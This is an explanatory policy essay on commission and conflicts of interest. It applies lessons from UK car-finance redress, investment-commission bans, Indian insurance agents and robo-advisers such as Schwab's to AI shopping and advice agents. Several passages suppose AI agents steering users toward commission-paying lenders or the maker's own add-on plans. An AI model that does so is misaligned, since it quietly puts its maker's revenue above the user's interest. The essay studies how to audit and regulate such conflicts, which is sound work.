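In March 2026 the FCA set up a compensation scheme for car loans made between 6 April 2007 and 1 November 2024. According to the FCA's *Millions of car finance customers to get payouts this year* (2026), 12.1 million agreements qualify, with an average payment of about £830. If three quarters of eligible customers claim, lenders will pay them £7.5bn. Lenders will also spend about £1.6bn on running the scheme, bringing the total to £9.1bn, according to the FCA's *Motor finance redress scheme* (2026). That total equals nearly ten years of the savings the regulator expected from the ban.

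A borrower qualifies if nobody clearly told them about at least one of three things. The first is a commission that the dealer could increase by raising the interest rate. The second is a commission worth at least 39% of the cost of the credit and at least 10% of the loan. The third is an arrangement that gave one lender exclusive rights or first refusal, unless the lender can show that its link to the manufacturer and dealer was visible, for instance through a shared name.

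Most people would receive the average of the commission and an estimate of their loss. For loans since April 2014, the estimate assumes that a fair rate would have been 17% lower than the one they paid. The buyer in the example paid 9%, so the fair rate would be about 7.5% and his loss £320. The average of that loss and the £626 commission is £473, before interest and any cap. This is well below the £835 he paid over the 5% minimum rate, but he might not have got that rate, since the dealer earned nothing at it. Borrowers with the largest commissions and another unfair feature would get the whole commission back, as Johnson did.

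Four organisations have challenged the scheme in the Upper Tribunal: the lender CA Auto Finance, the finance arms of Mercedes-Benz and Volkswagen, and the consumer group Consumer Voice. Foot Anstey's *The FCA faces legal challenges to its Motor Finance Redress Scheme* explains that Consumer Voice objects to how the scheme calculates compensation. In July the tribunal suspended the parts of the scheme that require lenders to calculate and pay compensation. The hearing will run from 16 February to 3 March 2027.

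On 26 November the FCA admitted that it had put a small group of loans in the wrong category when calculating the 17% figure. Wraight (2026), in *FCA admits motor finance categorisation errors*, reports that the error should change the average payment by less than £10. The error may still delay the case, because two challengers were about to submit expert evidence. The FCA has also asked Barclays to pause its settlement offers to customers. Customers who accept an early offer give up any further claim (Wraight, 2026, *FCA backs early car finance offers that match scheme, with acceptance final*).

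The FCA expects payments to begin in 2027 if the scheme survives and nobody appeals (*Motor finance scheme partially suspended*, 2026). They could slip to 2028 or later if the regulator has to revise the scheme. The earliest loans in the scheme date from April 2007. The ban came almost 14 years later, and the first payments would come at least six years after that, so the earliest borrowers would have waited about 20 years.

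The FCA argues that the alternative, settling complaints one by one, would cost lenders over £6bn more. That may be right, but an early ban would have been far cheaper than either. The ban doesn't seem to have left buyers short of credit. Wraight reports record car lending of £41bn in 2025 and further growth since, although lending might have grown faster without the ban.

### A shop's agent and a buyer's helper

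The Court compared the dealers to a wine waiter and a shop assistant, whose customers know they work for the restaurant or the shop. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the Court also compared them to a search engine. This reasoning applies easily to an agent run by a shop, but less well to one that a company presents as the buyer's own helper.

| What the Court considered | Car dealer | Shop's agent | Buyer's helper |
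| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Can the buyer see its interest in the sale? | Yes | Yes | Often not |
| Is finding a good deal a separate service? | No | No | Yes, perhaps the whole service |
| Can it commit the buyer to a deal? | No | Sometimes | Yes, usually after approval |
| Has it offered to put the buyer first? | No | Probably not | Depends on its terms and advertising |

Alexa for Shopping is probably a shop's agent, at least when it recommends goods that Amazon sells. OpenAI's Dots are closer to a buyer's helper. Meta's Muse is harder to place, because Meta doesn't sell the goods but plans to charge the businesses that do. Users who don't know about that fee have a stronger argument that they expected loyalty, since those who do know can hardly assume that Meta has no interest in the sale.

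The company that makes an AI helper might owe its user loyalty even if it never promised it. Skadden's *UK Supreme Court Clarifies Rules on Fiduciaries, Bribery and Disclosure* (2025) describes the relationship between a legal agent and the person it acts for as one of the classic fiduciary relationships. If a court decided that the company was the user's legal agent when its software placed an order, it would presume that the company owed her loyalty. The company would reply that it only supplies a tool and that the user makes the purchase. Its terms would probably say so, but courts also look at the background, which could include advertising that describes the product as a personal agent working for her.

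If the company were a fiduciary, a notice that it "may receive commission" wouldn't protect it. The Court held that a fiduciary must disclose all material facts and get the customer's fully informed consent. Without that consent, a shop or lender that knowingly paid the user's fiduciary could owe her the amount of the payment, so sellers would have their own reason to insist on proper disclosure.

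If the company weren't a fiduciary, the student would have little to claim. Her £1,400 loan costs about £144 in interest over two years, and the FCA's scheme generally treats commission of £150 or less on recent car loans as too small to have influenced anyone. That assumption is sensible for a dealer arranging one loan, but a company whose agent arranged 100,000 loans for £50 commission each would earn £5m, which is plenty of reason to choose the lender that pays commission.

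## Bans on commission for investment advice

Since the start of 2013, British investment advisers have had to charge their clients and can't take commission from the companies whose products they recommend. This goes further than the 2021 rule on British car loans, which banned only one kind of commission. Economic theory supports banning commission in only some markets, because commission can also give advisers a reason to do their job properly.

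### How commission sways an adviser

*Financial Advice* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2012) models an adviser who cares about his pay but also loses something when a client ends up with the wrong product. The loss might be a complaint, a damaged reputation or a bad conscience. If he cared only about money, he would always recommend whatever paid him most.

Suppose an adviser earns £900 commission on product A and £500 on product B, and an unsuitable sale costs him £1,000. Exactly one of the products suits each client. He thinks there is a 40% chance that A suits a particular client. If he recommends A, he expects £900 minus 60% of £1,000, which is £300. If he recommends B, he expects £500 minus 40% of £1,000, which is £100. He therefore recommends A, although B is more likely to suit the client.

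If the commissions on A and B are a and b, and an unsuitable sale costs the adviser c, he recommends A whenever its chance of suiting the client is above 1/2 − (a − b)/(2c). In the example, that threshold is 30%. The table keeps the £400 gap between the commissions and varies the cost of an unsuitable sale. It assumes that the chance of A suiting a client is spread evenly across clients, from 0% to 100%.

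| Cost of an unsuitable sale to the adviser | Chance of suiting above which he recommends A | Clients who get the right product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| £400 | 0% | 50% |
| £1,000 | 30% | 71% |
| £2,000 | 40% | 74% |
| Any of these, with equal commissions | 50% | 75% |

Equalising the commissions helps a lot when the adviser loses little from a bad sale, but hardly at all when he already loses £2,000. The company behind a shopping agent is probably closer to the £400 row, because a student who overspends on a good laptop rarely finds out, let alone complains.

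### When a ban helps and when it backfires

The effect of commission depends heavily on whether customers expect it to influence the advice. *How (not) to pay for advice* (Inderst and Ottaviani, 2011) models a market in which some customers allow for the adviser's commission and others think his advice is impartial. Firms make the most from the trusting customers by giving the advice away, raising the price of the product and paying the adviser more to recommend it. A rival that charged openly for honest advice would look expensive by comparison. Competition reduces the overcharging but doesn't end it, and firms gain too little from warning customers to do so.

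A ban helps in a market with trusting customers. Disclosure can also work if it makes people wary, but most of the experiments on labels and warnings give little reason to expect that. Trusting customers also seem to be common. Inderst and Ottaviani cite a survey of 6,000 Europeans who had recently bought financial products, in which more than half thought that the adviser or the provider's staff gave completely independent advice. Only about 5% of those who bought through an adviser or broker said they had paid a fee for the advice.

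The best argument against a ban concerns the adviser's effort. Suppose now that product A is specialised and suits one client in five. The adviser can find out whether it suits a client through an interview that costs him £250 of his time, and a bad sale still costs him £1,000.

If products A and B pay the same, the adviser skips the interview and recommends B to everyone. That costs him £200 per client on average, less than the interview would cost, and a fifth of his clients get the wrong product. If A pays £300 more than B, the interview also earns him an extra £60 on average. It is then worth £260 to him, so he does it and every client gets the right product. But if A pays £800 more, he skips the interview and recommends A to everyone, which is wrong for four clients in five.

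A moderately higher commission on a product that few people need can improve advice. The adviser could charge a fee for the interview instead, but a client can't easily check how much effort the adviser made. Inderst and Ottaviani's result also depends on customers understanding how commission influences advice, because firms that sell to trusting customers have no reason to limit the commission to £300.

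This argument is much weaker for software. If an agent could ask the same questions for £1, its maker would have reason to have it ask them without any commission, as long as the maker lost something from a bad recommendation.

Commission could also direct customers to efficient producers. In Inderst and Ottaviani's *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (2011), companies compete for the adviser's recommendation, and a company with lower costs can afford to pay more for it, so capping commission or forcing advisers to disclose it can have unintended effects. Ottaviani told Kellogg Insight, in *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers*, that this competition "adds efficiency", but he accepts that disclosure is good policy where a broker's future reputation doesn't matter. The theory also doesn't establish whether the company that pays the most has the lowest costs or just the highest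 prices.

### Mystery shoppers in India

In Indian life insurance, high commission seems to have gone with high prices. *Understanding the Advice of Commissions-Motivated Agents* (Anagol, Cole and Sarkar, 2013) reports on trained shoppers who visited insurance agents, described their needs and asked for a recommendation. The agents mostly sold either term insurance, which pays out only if the customer dies within a set period, or whole-life and endowment policies, which combine that cover with savings and cost far more.

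A 35-year-old man who wanted 500,000 rupees of cover could pay the state-owned insurer 25,186 rupees a year for 16 years for an endowment policy. He could instead buy term insurance for 2,767 rupees a year and put the difference into government savings certificates. After 25 years his savings would be worth 50% more than the endowment policy, and his family would have had at least as much cover throughout.

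The agent, however, had a financial incentive to sell the endowment policy. One bank's ceilings on first-year commission were 35% for whole-life plans and 25% for term plans. At those rates, the agent would earn about 8,800 rupees from the endowment policy in the example and about 690 from the term policy.

Some people value a policy that forces them to save. To rule out that reason for recommending whole-life insurance, shoppers in a pilot of 60 visits said they wanted cover and preferred to save in a bank. Agents recommended term insurance in only 9% of these visits. In a larger, later experiment, when term insurance suited the shopper best, 5% of agents recommended only term insurance and 74% recommended only whole-life insurance. One agent told a shopper that "term insurance is not for women".

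Agents also gave about as much weight to what a customer had heard as to what she needed. A shopper who said she wanted affordable cover was 12 percentage points more likely to get a recommendation that included term insurance, and one who said she had heard term insurance was good was 10 points more likely. When a shopper needed term insurance but favored whole-life, mentioning a rival agent made agents about 10 points more likely to recommend term insurance, though mostly in addition to a whole-life policy.

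The shoppers told Anagol and colleagues that agents usually began by working out how much the customer could pay each month rather than how much cover she needed. The agents used this amount to set the size of the sale, though working it out looks like an affordability check. An AI shopping agent could treat a user's spending limit in the same way.

During the study, India's insurance regulator began requiring agents to disclose their commission on unit-linked policies, which invest the customer's savings in shares. Before the rule took effect on 1 July 2010, agents recommended these policies to 80–90% of the shoppers who asked about them. Afterwards, they recommended them to 40–65%. Agents switched to recommending whole-life policies, which earned them high commissions and had no such disclosure rule. They were no more likely than before to recommend term insurance.

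The shoppers happened to visit more agents of the state-owned insurer after the change, which could explain part of the fall. Allowing for this and other differences reduces the estimated drop from 25 points to 19, and for private insurers alone the drop is too uncertain to rely on. Anagol and colleagues conclude that disclosure rules need to cover all products that can replace each other. A commission ban that covered only some products would have the same weakness. If a rule stopped an AI company from taking commission on loans but not on extended warranties, its agent might recommend warranties more often.

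### What replaced commission in Britain

Britain's ban came out of the Retail Distribution Review, which the FCA's predecessor launched in 2006. The review also raised the qualifications advisers need and required them to say whether their advice was independent or restricted to certain products. From April 2014, similar limits on payments applied to investment platforms, the websites through which people and their advisers buy funds.

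The clearest effect was on what advisers sold. Europe Economics' *Retail Distribution Review Post Implementation Review* (2014), which the FCA commissioned, found that the most expensive share classes received 60% of the money the public put into funds in January 2012 and 20% by May 2014. Share classes are versions of a fund that hold the same investments at different charges. Sales of investment bonds, which could pay an adviser up to 7.5% of the money invested, fell sharply, and sales of cheap index funds rose.

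Some of this would have happened anyway. Banks, which had sold many of the bonds, were leaving the advice business, and cheaper share classes were becoming easier to buy. But these changes were gradual, while the mix of sales shifted suddenly around the date of the ban, which is good evidence that commission had been biasing advice.

Two kinds of bias survived the ban. In 2013 the FCA found that many advisers and product companies had agreements that might breach its rules, including payments that could have the same effect as commission. Most advisers also now charge a percentage of what the client invests, often only if she invests, so they have a reason to suggest investing £50,000 instead of paying off £50,000 of a mortgage, whichever fund they recommend.

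The effect on cost is less encouraging. Before the ban, a typical share fund charged 1.5% a year, of which 0.5% went to the adviser, 0.25% to the platform and 0.75% to the fund company. New share classes without the adviser and platform payments charged roughly 0.54% to 0.71%, so fund companies kept about as much as before. Europe Economics found that product charges had fallen by at least the amount of the old commission and that advice had become more expensive, but couldn't say whether clients paid more or less overall.

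By the time of the FCA's *Evaluation of the impact of the Retail Distribution Review* (2020), advisers charged on average 2.4% of the money invested for initial advice and 0.8% a year for ongoing advice. Including fund and other portfolio charges, clients paid about 1.9% a year in total. On £150,000, that is an initial fee of £3,600 and then £2,850 a year.

Clients can now see the price of advice, but advisers don't seem to compete much on it. More than 80% of continuing services charged one of three round percentages, and services at 1% a year weren't noticeably different from those at 0.5%. Firms that offered both one-off and continuing advice placed over 90% of new customers in continuing advice. Many clients didn't know what they were paying and judged the advice by how their investments had done. Similarly, a student who paid a monthly fee for a shopping agent might judge its advice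 by whether she liked the laptop it recommended, which would be a poor guide to the quality of the advice.

### Who went without advice

Before the ban, Deloitte estimated in 2012 that up to 5.5 million people who had received advice might stop paying for it or lose access to it. Europe Economics thinks this is probably too high, because Deloitte counted everybody who bought through a bank's adviser as having received advice.

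In the year to March 2014, advisers dropped about 310,000 clients they found unprofitable and turned away about 60,000 potential clients, but they also took on 820,000 new ones. Only 1% of investors without an adviser said no adviser would be interested in them. Adviser numbers rose from 35,000 in 2012 to 36,400 in 2019, according to MoneyAge's *FCA publishes evaluation of work on financial advice market*. The number of people taking advice grew from 3.1 million in 2017 to 4.1 million (8% of adults) in 2020.

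None of these figures compares the same measure of demand before and after the ban. The consultancy Fundscape estimated that 10–13% of people used professional advice before it and 7–10% just after. This suggests a fall, but the ranges meet at 10%, and banks were leaving the advice market at the same time.

People with small sums to invest are most at risk of losing access to advice. Advisers told the FCA that taking on a new client costs them around £1,000, mostly for interviews and gathering facts. At a fee of 2.4%, a firm recovers that only if the client invests at least about £41,700. Someone with £10,000 would bring in £240, whereas an investment bond that paid 7.5% commission would have brought in £750 from the same person. Commission could therefore make small customers worth visiting, but it charged them more than three times as much, in a form they were unlikely to notice.

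The claim that a ban prices small customers out is therefore partly right. Losing access to an adviser hurts a customer who would have received decent advice, but it may help one whose adviser would have sold her an expensive bond. Regulators repeatedly caught banks mis-selling before the ban. People who stop getting advice don't always do well on their own, though. In 2020, 8.4 million British adults with at least £10,000 to invest had received no formal help with their decisions in the past year. Of all adults with more than £10,000, 37% held everything in cash.

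The FCA illustrated the cost of holding cash with £10,000 saved from 2008 to 2018, which would have grown to £11,720 in cash and £21,905 if invested. That period favours shares because it starts in a financial crisis. The ban also can't be the main reason people hold cash, because two thirds of those who hadn't sought full advice said they didn't think they needed it.

The 2020 evaluation found that many firms had considered cheaper, one-off advice and rejected it. Simpler advice barely reduced the cost of taking on a client, and ten customers with £25,000 each brought in no more revenue than one with £250,000. Some firms also avoided giving more personal guidance because they feared it would legally count as advice.

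Britain's response is "targeted support", which firms have been able to offer since April 2026. A firm can suggest an investment or course of action designed for a group of customers in similar circumstances, without fully assessing each person. For example, it might suggest a simple fund to customers who have held a large sum in cash for years and have no expensive debts. This should avoid most of the £1,000 cost, but the suitability check is weaker. The fund could be wrong for a customer who is about to lose her job, if the firm never asked about her employment.

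### The Netherlands, Australia and the EU

The Dutch ban also began in 2013 and covered more products, including mortgages. The law firm Latham & Watkins, describing a study for the European Commission, says that investors in Britain and the Netherlands moved from advice by banks and insurers to independent advisers, online platforms or making their own decisions. The FCA thought Dutch investors suffered less from a lack of advice because they were more confident and had better online tools. A ban may therefore do less harm where people can manage without an adviser.

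Australia banned most commission on investment advice in 2013 but let life insurers keep paying it, and later capped the amount. The FCA compared Australia with Switzerland, which regulates advice much less heavily, and found evidence in both countries that poor transparency can lead to high advice charges, so removing commission doesn't by itself make fees easy to compare.

Since 2018, EU rules have barred advisers who call themselves independent from keeping commission, but other advisers can still take it under certain conditions. Britain applied the same ban to advisers who recommend from a restricted range, as the Regulatory Policy Committee's *Grouped MiFID II Final Opinion* (2018) explains. The European Commission considered a full ban but in 2023 proposed one only for sales without advice. The European Parliament and the member states then removed that proposal from their versions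 of the law.

Opponents of a full ban argued that savers with little money would lose access to advice. Britain's experience partly supports them, but it also shows how much commission-funded advice was biased towards expensive products.

### Small customers and cheap software

An AI agent could make small customers profitable to advise by lowering the cost of gathering the facts. If that cost fell from £1,000 to an illustrative £5, a 2.4% fee would cover it on an investment of about £210. The FCA found in 2020 that technology hadn't yet cut the cost of taking on clients, though one firm said it could reduce the preparation for a yearly review from six hours to 45 minutes.

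Europe Economics warned that a mistake in an automated adviser could affect every customer and leave a record that the regulator could use as evidence. A firm still has to hold money against that risk, and a duty to give suitable advice increases the risk.

The harder problem is what people are willing to pay. In an online experiment that Inderst and Ottaviani cite, about a third of people seemed to dislike a sure fee more than a larger cost hidden in the price. If Meta charged sellers 4%, someone who bought $1,000 of goods a year through Muse would bring in $40, while a $20 monthly subscription would cost $240 a year. If a ban made the subscription compulsory, many light users would leave, even if their conversations cost Meta almost nothing.

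But Meta wouldn't have to charge everyone $240. It could charge the user a small flat fee per purchase, or per search so that it would still earn money when it told her to keep her old laptop. She would then pay roughly what the sellers had been paying for her. Because the agent costs little to run, these fees could be low enough for small customers to afford, unlike those of a human adviser who needed £1,000 to get started.

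A ban would also affect companies unequally. Inderst and Ottaviani point out that capping or disclosing commission can favour firms that sell their own products over independent brokers, because it is hard to measure what a firm's own staff gain from a sale. Amazon could recommend its own brands without receiving commission, while an independent agent that compared every shop would lose its income from all of them. A regulator could not stop Amazon from earning money on what it sells, so to treat the two alike it would have to restrict how Amazon's assistant ranks Amazon's goods.

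## Automated investment advisers

Robo-advisers use a questionnaire and an algorithm to choose a client's investment portfolio. In the US they owe clients a fiduciary duty, which makes them the best precedent for software bound by a duty of care. They also serve many customers whom human advisers would find unprofitable. D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018) report in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* that at the end of 2017 Betterment, one of the largest robo-advisers, managed about $12 billion for 306,000 customers, or about $39,000 each, with no more than 200 employees.

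### From questionnaire to portfolio

Suppose the 45-year-old nurse with $50,000 to invest for retirement goes to a robo-adviser instead of a broker. It asks her age, income, savings and goal, when she will need the money, and what she would do if her investments lost a fifth of their value. It then uses her answers to score her aversion to risk.

Next, the algorithm looks for the portfolio with the highest expected return for the risk she accepts. The usual starting point is mean-variance optimisation, which the economist Harry Markowitz published in 1952. In the simplest case, she divides her money between a share fund and cash, and the proportion in shares is e/(Aσ²), where e is the extra yearly return the firm expects from shares over cash, A is her risk aversion and σ is the volatility of shares, a measure of how much their returns vary. The table assumes e is 4% and σ is 16%.

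| What she would do after a 20% fall | Risk aversion (A) | Proportion in shares | Amount in shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sell everything | 8 | 20% | $9,800 |
| Wait | 4 | 39% | $19,500 |
| Buy more | 2 | 78% | $39,100 |

The firm's assumptions matter as well as her answers. If it expected shares to earn only 3% more than cash, the middle portfolio would hold 29% in shares instead of 39%. Real robo-advisers choose among many kinds of assets, buy cheap funds that track a market, and trade occasionally to restore the chosen mix. They usually keep the details of their methods secret.

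### The fiduciary duty applied to an algorithm

In February 2017 the SEC's staff published guidance confirming that robo-advisers are fiduciaries and advising them on disclosure, suitability and compliance, as Morgan Lewis explains in *SEC Weighs In on Robo-Advisers*. The guidance created no new rules. Like any other registered adviser, a robo-adviser must disclose all material facts and take reasonable care not to mislead clients.

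SEC staff asked firms to consider whether their questionnaires collect enough information to support advice in the client's best interest, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC provides robo-adviser guidance* (2017). The questions should also be clear, and firms should have a way to handle contradictory answers. For example, if a client says that she can't bear any loss and then picks the riskiest portfolio, the website could point out the contradiction or pass her case to an employee. The staff also suggested that firms test their code before using it and monitor it afterwards.

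The guidance therefore allowed a form to replace an interview. Everyone who fills out a form gets the same questions, so relevant facts can be missed if nobody thought to ask about them. The nurse could answer every question truthfully and still end up investing money she should have used to pay off a credit card.

### Schwab's cash

Charles Schwab launched its robo-adviser, Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, in March 2015 and advertised it as having no advisory or hidden fees. The algorithm kept part of clients' money in cash. Schwab moved that cash to its own bank, lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and what it paid clients, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022).

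Suppose the algorithm kept $6,000, or 12%, of the nurse's $50,000 in cash. If Schwab's bank paid her 0.1% and lent the money at 3%, Schwab would earn $174 a year, or about 0.35% of her account. If she could have earned 2% on bonds instead, holding the cash would cost her $114 a year. Neither amount would appear as a fee on her statement.

Schwab said in its official filings that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount of cash in clients' portfolios. But its own analyses showed that in most market conditions the cash would lower clients' returns without lowering their risk. The SEC's enforcement director, Gurbir Grewal, said the amount was really "decided by how much money the company wanted to make". In June 2022 three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million (a $135 million penalty and about $52 million in repaid gains and interest) without admitting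 or denying the SEC's findings.

The SEC's charges concerned what Schwab had told clients, so the case doesn't establish that holding the cash was illegal. Schwab defended the arrangement as a choice investors could make to pay no advisory fee and let Schwab hold some of their money in cash. That can be reasonable for someone who understands it, but investors couldn't judge it properly from an advertisement that promised no hidden fees.

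Clients could see how much cash they held, but not why. A large cash holding might have been cautious advice, and the evidence that it wasn't was in Schwab's internal analyses, which the SEC could demand but an ordinary client could not. On 7 June 2022, six days before the SEC announced the settlement, a federal judge in California dismissed a class action accusing Schwab of over-investing clients in cash, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SEC Slams Schwab for $186M Over Misleading No Hidden Fee Ads* (2022).

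Some ordinary checks on brokers would also have missed the problem. An examiner can compare one broker's sales with his colleagues' and investigate anyone who sells far more of an expensive fund. That comparison finds no outlier when an algorithm gives every client too much cash. Testing the code for errors wouldn't have helped either, because the code did what the company wanted. A better test is to run the algorithm again for the same clients without the cash requirement, then compare the expected returns at the same level of risk.

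A shopping agent could have a similar rule, such as adding a protection plan sold by the agent's maker to every student's laptop order. Even if the agent described the plan accurately and treated every student alike, the company would still make money from students who didn't need it.

### The SEC's abandoned rule on algorithms

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule on conflicts of interest in software. Brokers and advisers would have had to examine any technology they used to interact with investors. If it put the firm's interest ahead of the investors', the firm would have had to eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect. The rule would have filled the gap that Regulation Best Interest leaves for such conflicts.

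Disclosure alone would not have been enough under the SEC's proposal. Mayer Brown's *SEC Proposes Rules on Broker-Dealer and Investment Adviser Use of Predictive Data* (2023) explains that the SEC doubted whether investors could use disclosures about complex algorithms that draw on large amounts of data and constantly interact with investors. The proposal also covered unintended conflicts of interest. In an example from the SEC's *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), an algorithm drifts towards recommending whatever earns the firm most, and a chatbot quickly spreads that advice to many investors.

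Critics objected mainly to the rule's scope. DarrowEverett's *Danger, Does Not Compute* points out that the definition of a "covered technology" included not only large language models but also lookup tables and correlation matrices. A firm might have had to assess a simple retirement calculator for conflicts. The Insured Retirement Institute, a trade body, complained that the rule's burdens were broad and prescriptive. These objections were good reasons to narrow the definition, but they didn't address the concern about algorithms like Schwab's.

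The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025 along with 13 others, and said any future action would start with a new proposal. Robo-advisers still owe their clients a fiduciary duty. But a firm whose software favours the firm's own products can still rely largely on disclosing that conflict of interest.

### Who gained from automated advice

The best-known evidence on outcomes comes from D'Acunto and colleagues, who studied investors using a free portfolio tool that an Indian brokerage firm introduced in July 2015. The tool loaded an investor's shares, calculated better proportions for them from three years of prices, and offered to make all the necessary trades with one click.

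The firm's human advisers also telephoned clients to promote the tool. This let the researchers compare clients who answered and used it during the call with clients called the same day who didn't pick up. This comparison is better than one between users and non-users, who differed in wealth and trading habits, but it is imperfect because the first group had also agreed to try the tool.

Investors who had held only one or two stocks gained most. They roughly doubled the number they held, their portfolios became less volatile and their returns improved relative to the market. Those who already held more than ten earned no higher returns on average, but they traded more and so paid the firm more in fees. Users of all kinds became less prone to common mistakes, such as selling winning stocks too early and keeping losing ones.

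The tool achieved this without a real suitability check. Fewer than 5% of users told it what risk or return they wanted, and it considered only their shares. Spreading the risk is good advice for almost anyone with all their money in two companies. Personal questions help more when customers have already got the basics right, and more still when the decision is whether to invest at all.

### Can a chatbot learn what the client needs?

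About half of adults in the US and the UK say they use language models for financial guidance, according to surveys that Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues (2026) cite in *AI Financial Advice*. A chatbot has no fixed questionnaire, so it has to choose which questions to ask.

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a small model, Llama-3.1 8B, could identify investors' preferences by interviewing them. Each of the 64 participants played an investor described in a short story, and the model tried to find out three preferences, such as whether the investor wanted regular dividends. It identified 70% of the preferences on average, compared with 85% for a human expert and the 50% expected from guessing. It came close to the expert with two of the three investors, but with the third, who liked risk and undervalued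 companies, it scored 53% against the expert's 89%.

Some errors came from the participants, who confused "growth" shares with "value" shares, for example. The model also sometimes recorded preferences that contradicted what people had told it, especially when they sounded unsure. A suitability duty is supposed to protect clients who don't know the vocabulary.

Participants then discussed four shares with the model and ranked them. The researchers compared the rankings with an expert's on a scale from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for a perfect match. The score was 0.11 when the model knew nothing about the investor's preferences, 0.48 when it had identified most of them correctly, and −0.23 when it hadn't. Part of the gap between the last two scores may come from differences between participants, since those who explained themselves clearly may also have been better at ranking shares.

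Participants couldn't tell whether the adviser knew anything about them. On a seven-point scale, they rated its understanding of their needs at 5.8 when it knew nothing about them and 5.7 when it did. In a separate comparison, they were more willing to use a cheerful, extroverted version than a careful one, although it led to worse rankings. The model is now old and was small even then, but people may not get better at judging advisers as models improve.

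### Does the advice fit?

Newer models give broadly sensible advice. Choukhmane and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to write requests for help with saving and investing, gave these to GPT-5.2, and simulated the lives of people who followed its advice every year. Nearly all the simulated people had more than $10,000 in savings by age 30. They invested mostly in diversified funds and held fewer shares as they aged past 45. Many Americans do worse on all of these measures. The main results were similar with Gemini 3 Flash and the more recent GPT-5.6 Terra.

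The advice was weaker in its details. GPT-5.2 favoured round numbers, and it told people who had lost their jobs to cut spending sharply even when they had savings to live on. It also recommended fewer shares to women than to men. About two thirds of this gap arose because men and women wrote different requests. The rest remained when the researchers added "I am a man" or the female equivalent to otherwise identical requests. Simulated investors who followed the advice given to men had around 5% more wealth at 60. Since the wording of a request can change the advice this much, an adviser that doesn't ask questions before answering will serve some clients worse than others.

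Models also rely heavily on one fact about the client. In *One Size Fits None*, Ross and Lo (2026) asked GPT-4o and three versions of GPT-5.4 to build portfolios for 1,000 invented clients. In most cases, the client's stated appetite for risk accounted for 57% to 88% of the predictive power of the client's details, and income for very little. GPT-5.4 itself used more of those details. Ross and Lo say that advice based on a single factor is unsuitable by the legal standard. That goes too far, because the rules require a broker to consider a client's age and income but don't say how much each should change the portfolio.

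This reliance matters because people don't answer the risk question consistently. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used a US survey that asked the same people in 2007 and 2009 how much financial risk they would take. Given four possible answers, 41% chose a different one the second time. The researchers described 800 of these households to seven current AI models twice, changing only the risk answer. They also gave the models some identical requests twice to measure how much the advice varied by chance.

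| Model | Change in recommended stock share when the risk answer changed | Change when the request was identical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24 points | 1.0 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 points | 1.0 points |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 35 points | 0.6 points |
| Grok 4.7 | 35 points | 1.7 points |
| Mistral Large 4 | 34 points | 4.2 points |

Thirty-two percentage points of the nurse's $50,000 is $16,000. Some people had good reason to change their answers, because a financial crisis occurred between the two surveys. But the models' advice changed about as much on average when the researchers used answers that 171 other people gave six months apart, with no crisis in between.

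Bakshi and colleagues calculate the fraction of a change in a client's answer that an adviser should act on as (ρ − R²)/(1 − R²). Here ρ is the answer's reliability, which they estimate from how closely the two answers agree, and R² is how much of the answer other facts about the client already predict. With ρ at 0.47 and R² at 0.21, the fraction is 0.33. The models changed their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as this justifies.

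That comparison depends on treating differences between the two answers as noise. If the answer were much more reliable, at 0.8, Claude Sonnet 5.5 would be close to the benchmark, but the other six models would still overreact. A traditional robo-adviser that relied on one question would also overreact. In the simple formula above, one answer raised the nurse's allocation to shares from 39% to 78%.

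Instructions to the model didn't solve the problem. Telling it to act in the client's best interest barely changed the results. Some models became steadier when told that answers to the risk question are unreliable, but clients who had refused all risk were then advised to hold 22% in stocks instead of 4%, which a suitability duty could hardly allow.

Asking the client worked much better. In a scripted test, the adviser told the client that her answer differed from her previous one and asked about it. When she said she had picked the wrong answer, the average change in advice fell from 33.5 points to 1.9. When she confirmed that she had changed her mind, the models followed her new answer. The scripted replies were perfectly clear, unlike some that people gave Takayanagi's model, so the improvement would probably be smaller in practice.

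### What software makes easier and harder

An auditor can present the same client to an AI adviser thousands of times and change one fact at a time, whereas a mystery shopper can't repeat a visit to a car dealer with everything else unchanged. The main audit by Bakshi and colleagues took 47,264 requests and cost about $98.

An agent's maker could also keep a complete record of the conversation, the system prompt, the products the agent considered and the model version. The agent's own explanation is less useful to an auditor. When GPT-5.4 searched the web, other models rated its explanations higher, but the portfolios it recommended to different clients became more alike. An auditor should therefore test what changes the agent's recommendation instead of relying on its explanation.

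Vague requests are harder for an agent to handle than for a robo-adviser, which won't produce a portfolio until the client has completed its form. A chatbot can answer "where should I put $50,000?" at once. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) found that each model then falls back on its own default attitude to risk, and that Llama's was more cautious than GPT's. A suitability duty for agents would need to say which facts the agent must have before it recommends anything. To recommend a laptop, it needs only a few, such as what the student will use it for and what she can spend.

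A company can also change its model, and the new one may respond differently to the same instructions. The warning about unreliable answers cut the weight that Claude Sonnet 5.5, Grok 4.7 and Mistral Large 4 gave to the risk question by more than half, but it cut GPT-6.1 Sol's by only about 9%. A company that had tested its prompt on one of these models would know little about how the prompt worked on another, so it would need to repeat its suitability tests with every new version.

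## What British and EU rules already ask of AI agents

Meta launched Muse in the UK on 24 November 2026, after first releasing it in North America, so British rules now apply to an agent whose maker plans to charge sellers a fee. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, had been talking to Meta for several weeks. The CMA (2026) said Meta had changed its terms to make them fairer to consumers, but did not specify which terms.

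### Answering for an agent as for an employee

The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) treats an AI agent much like a member of staff. A business is responsible for what the agent does, even if another company designed or supplied it. The business should tell customers they are dealing with AI if that might affect their decisions. It should test the agent before using it, have people check its work regularly and fix problems quickly, especially if the agent deals with large numbers of people or vulnerable customers.

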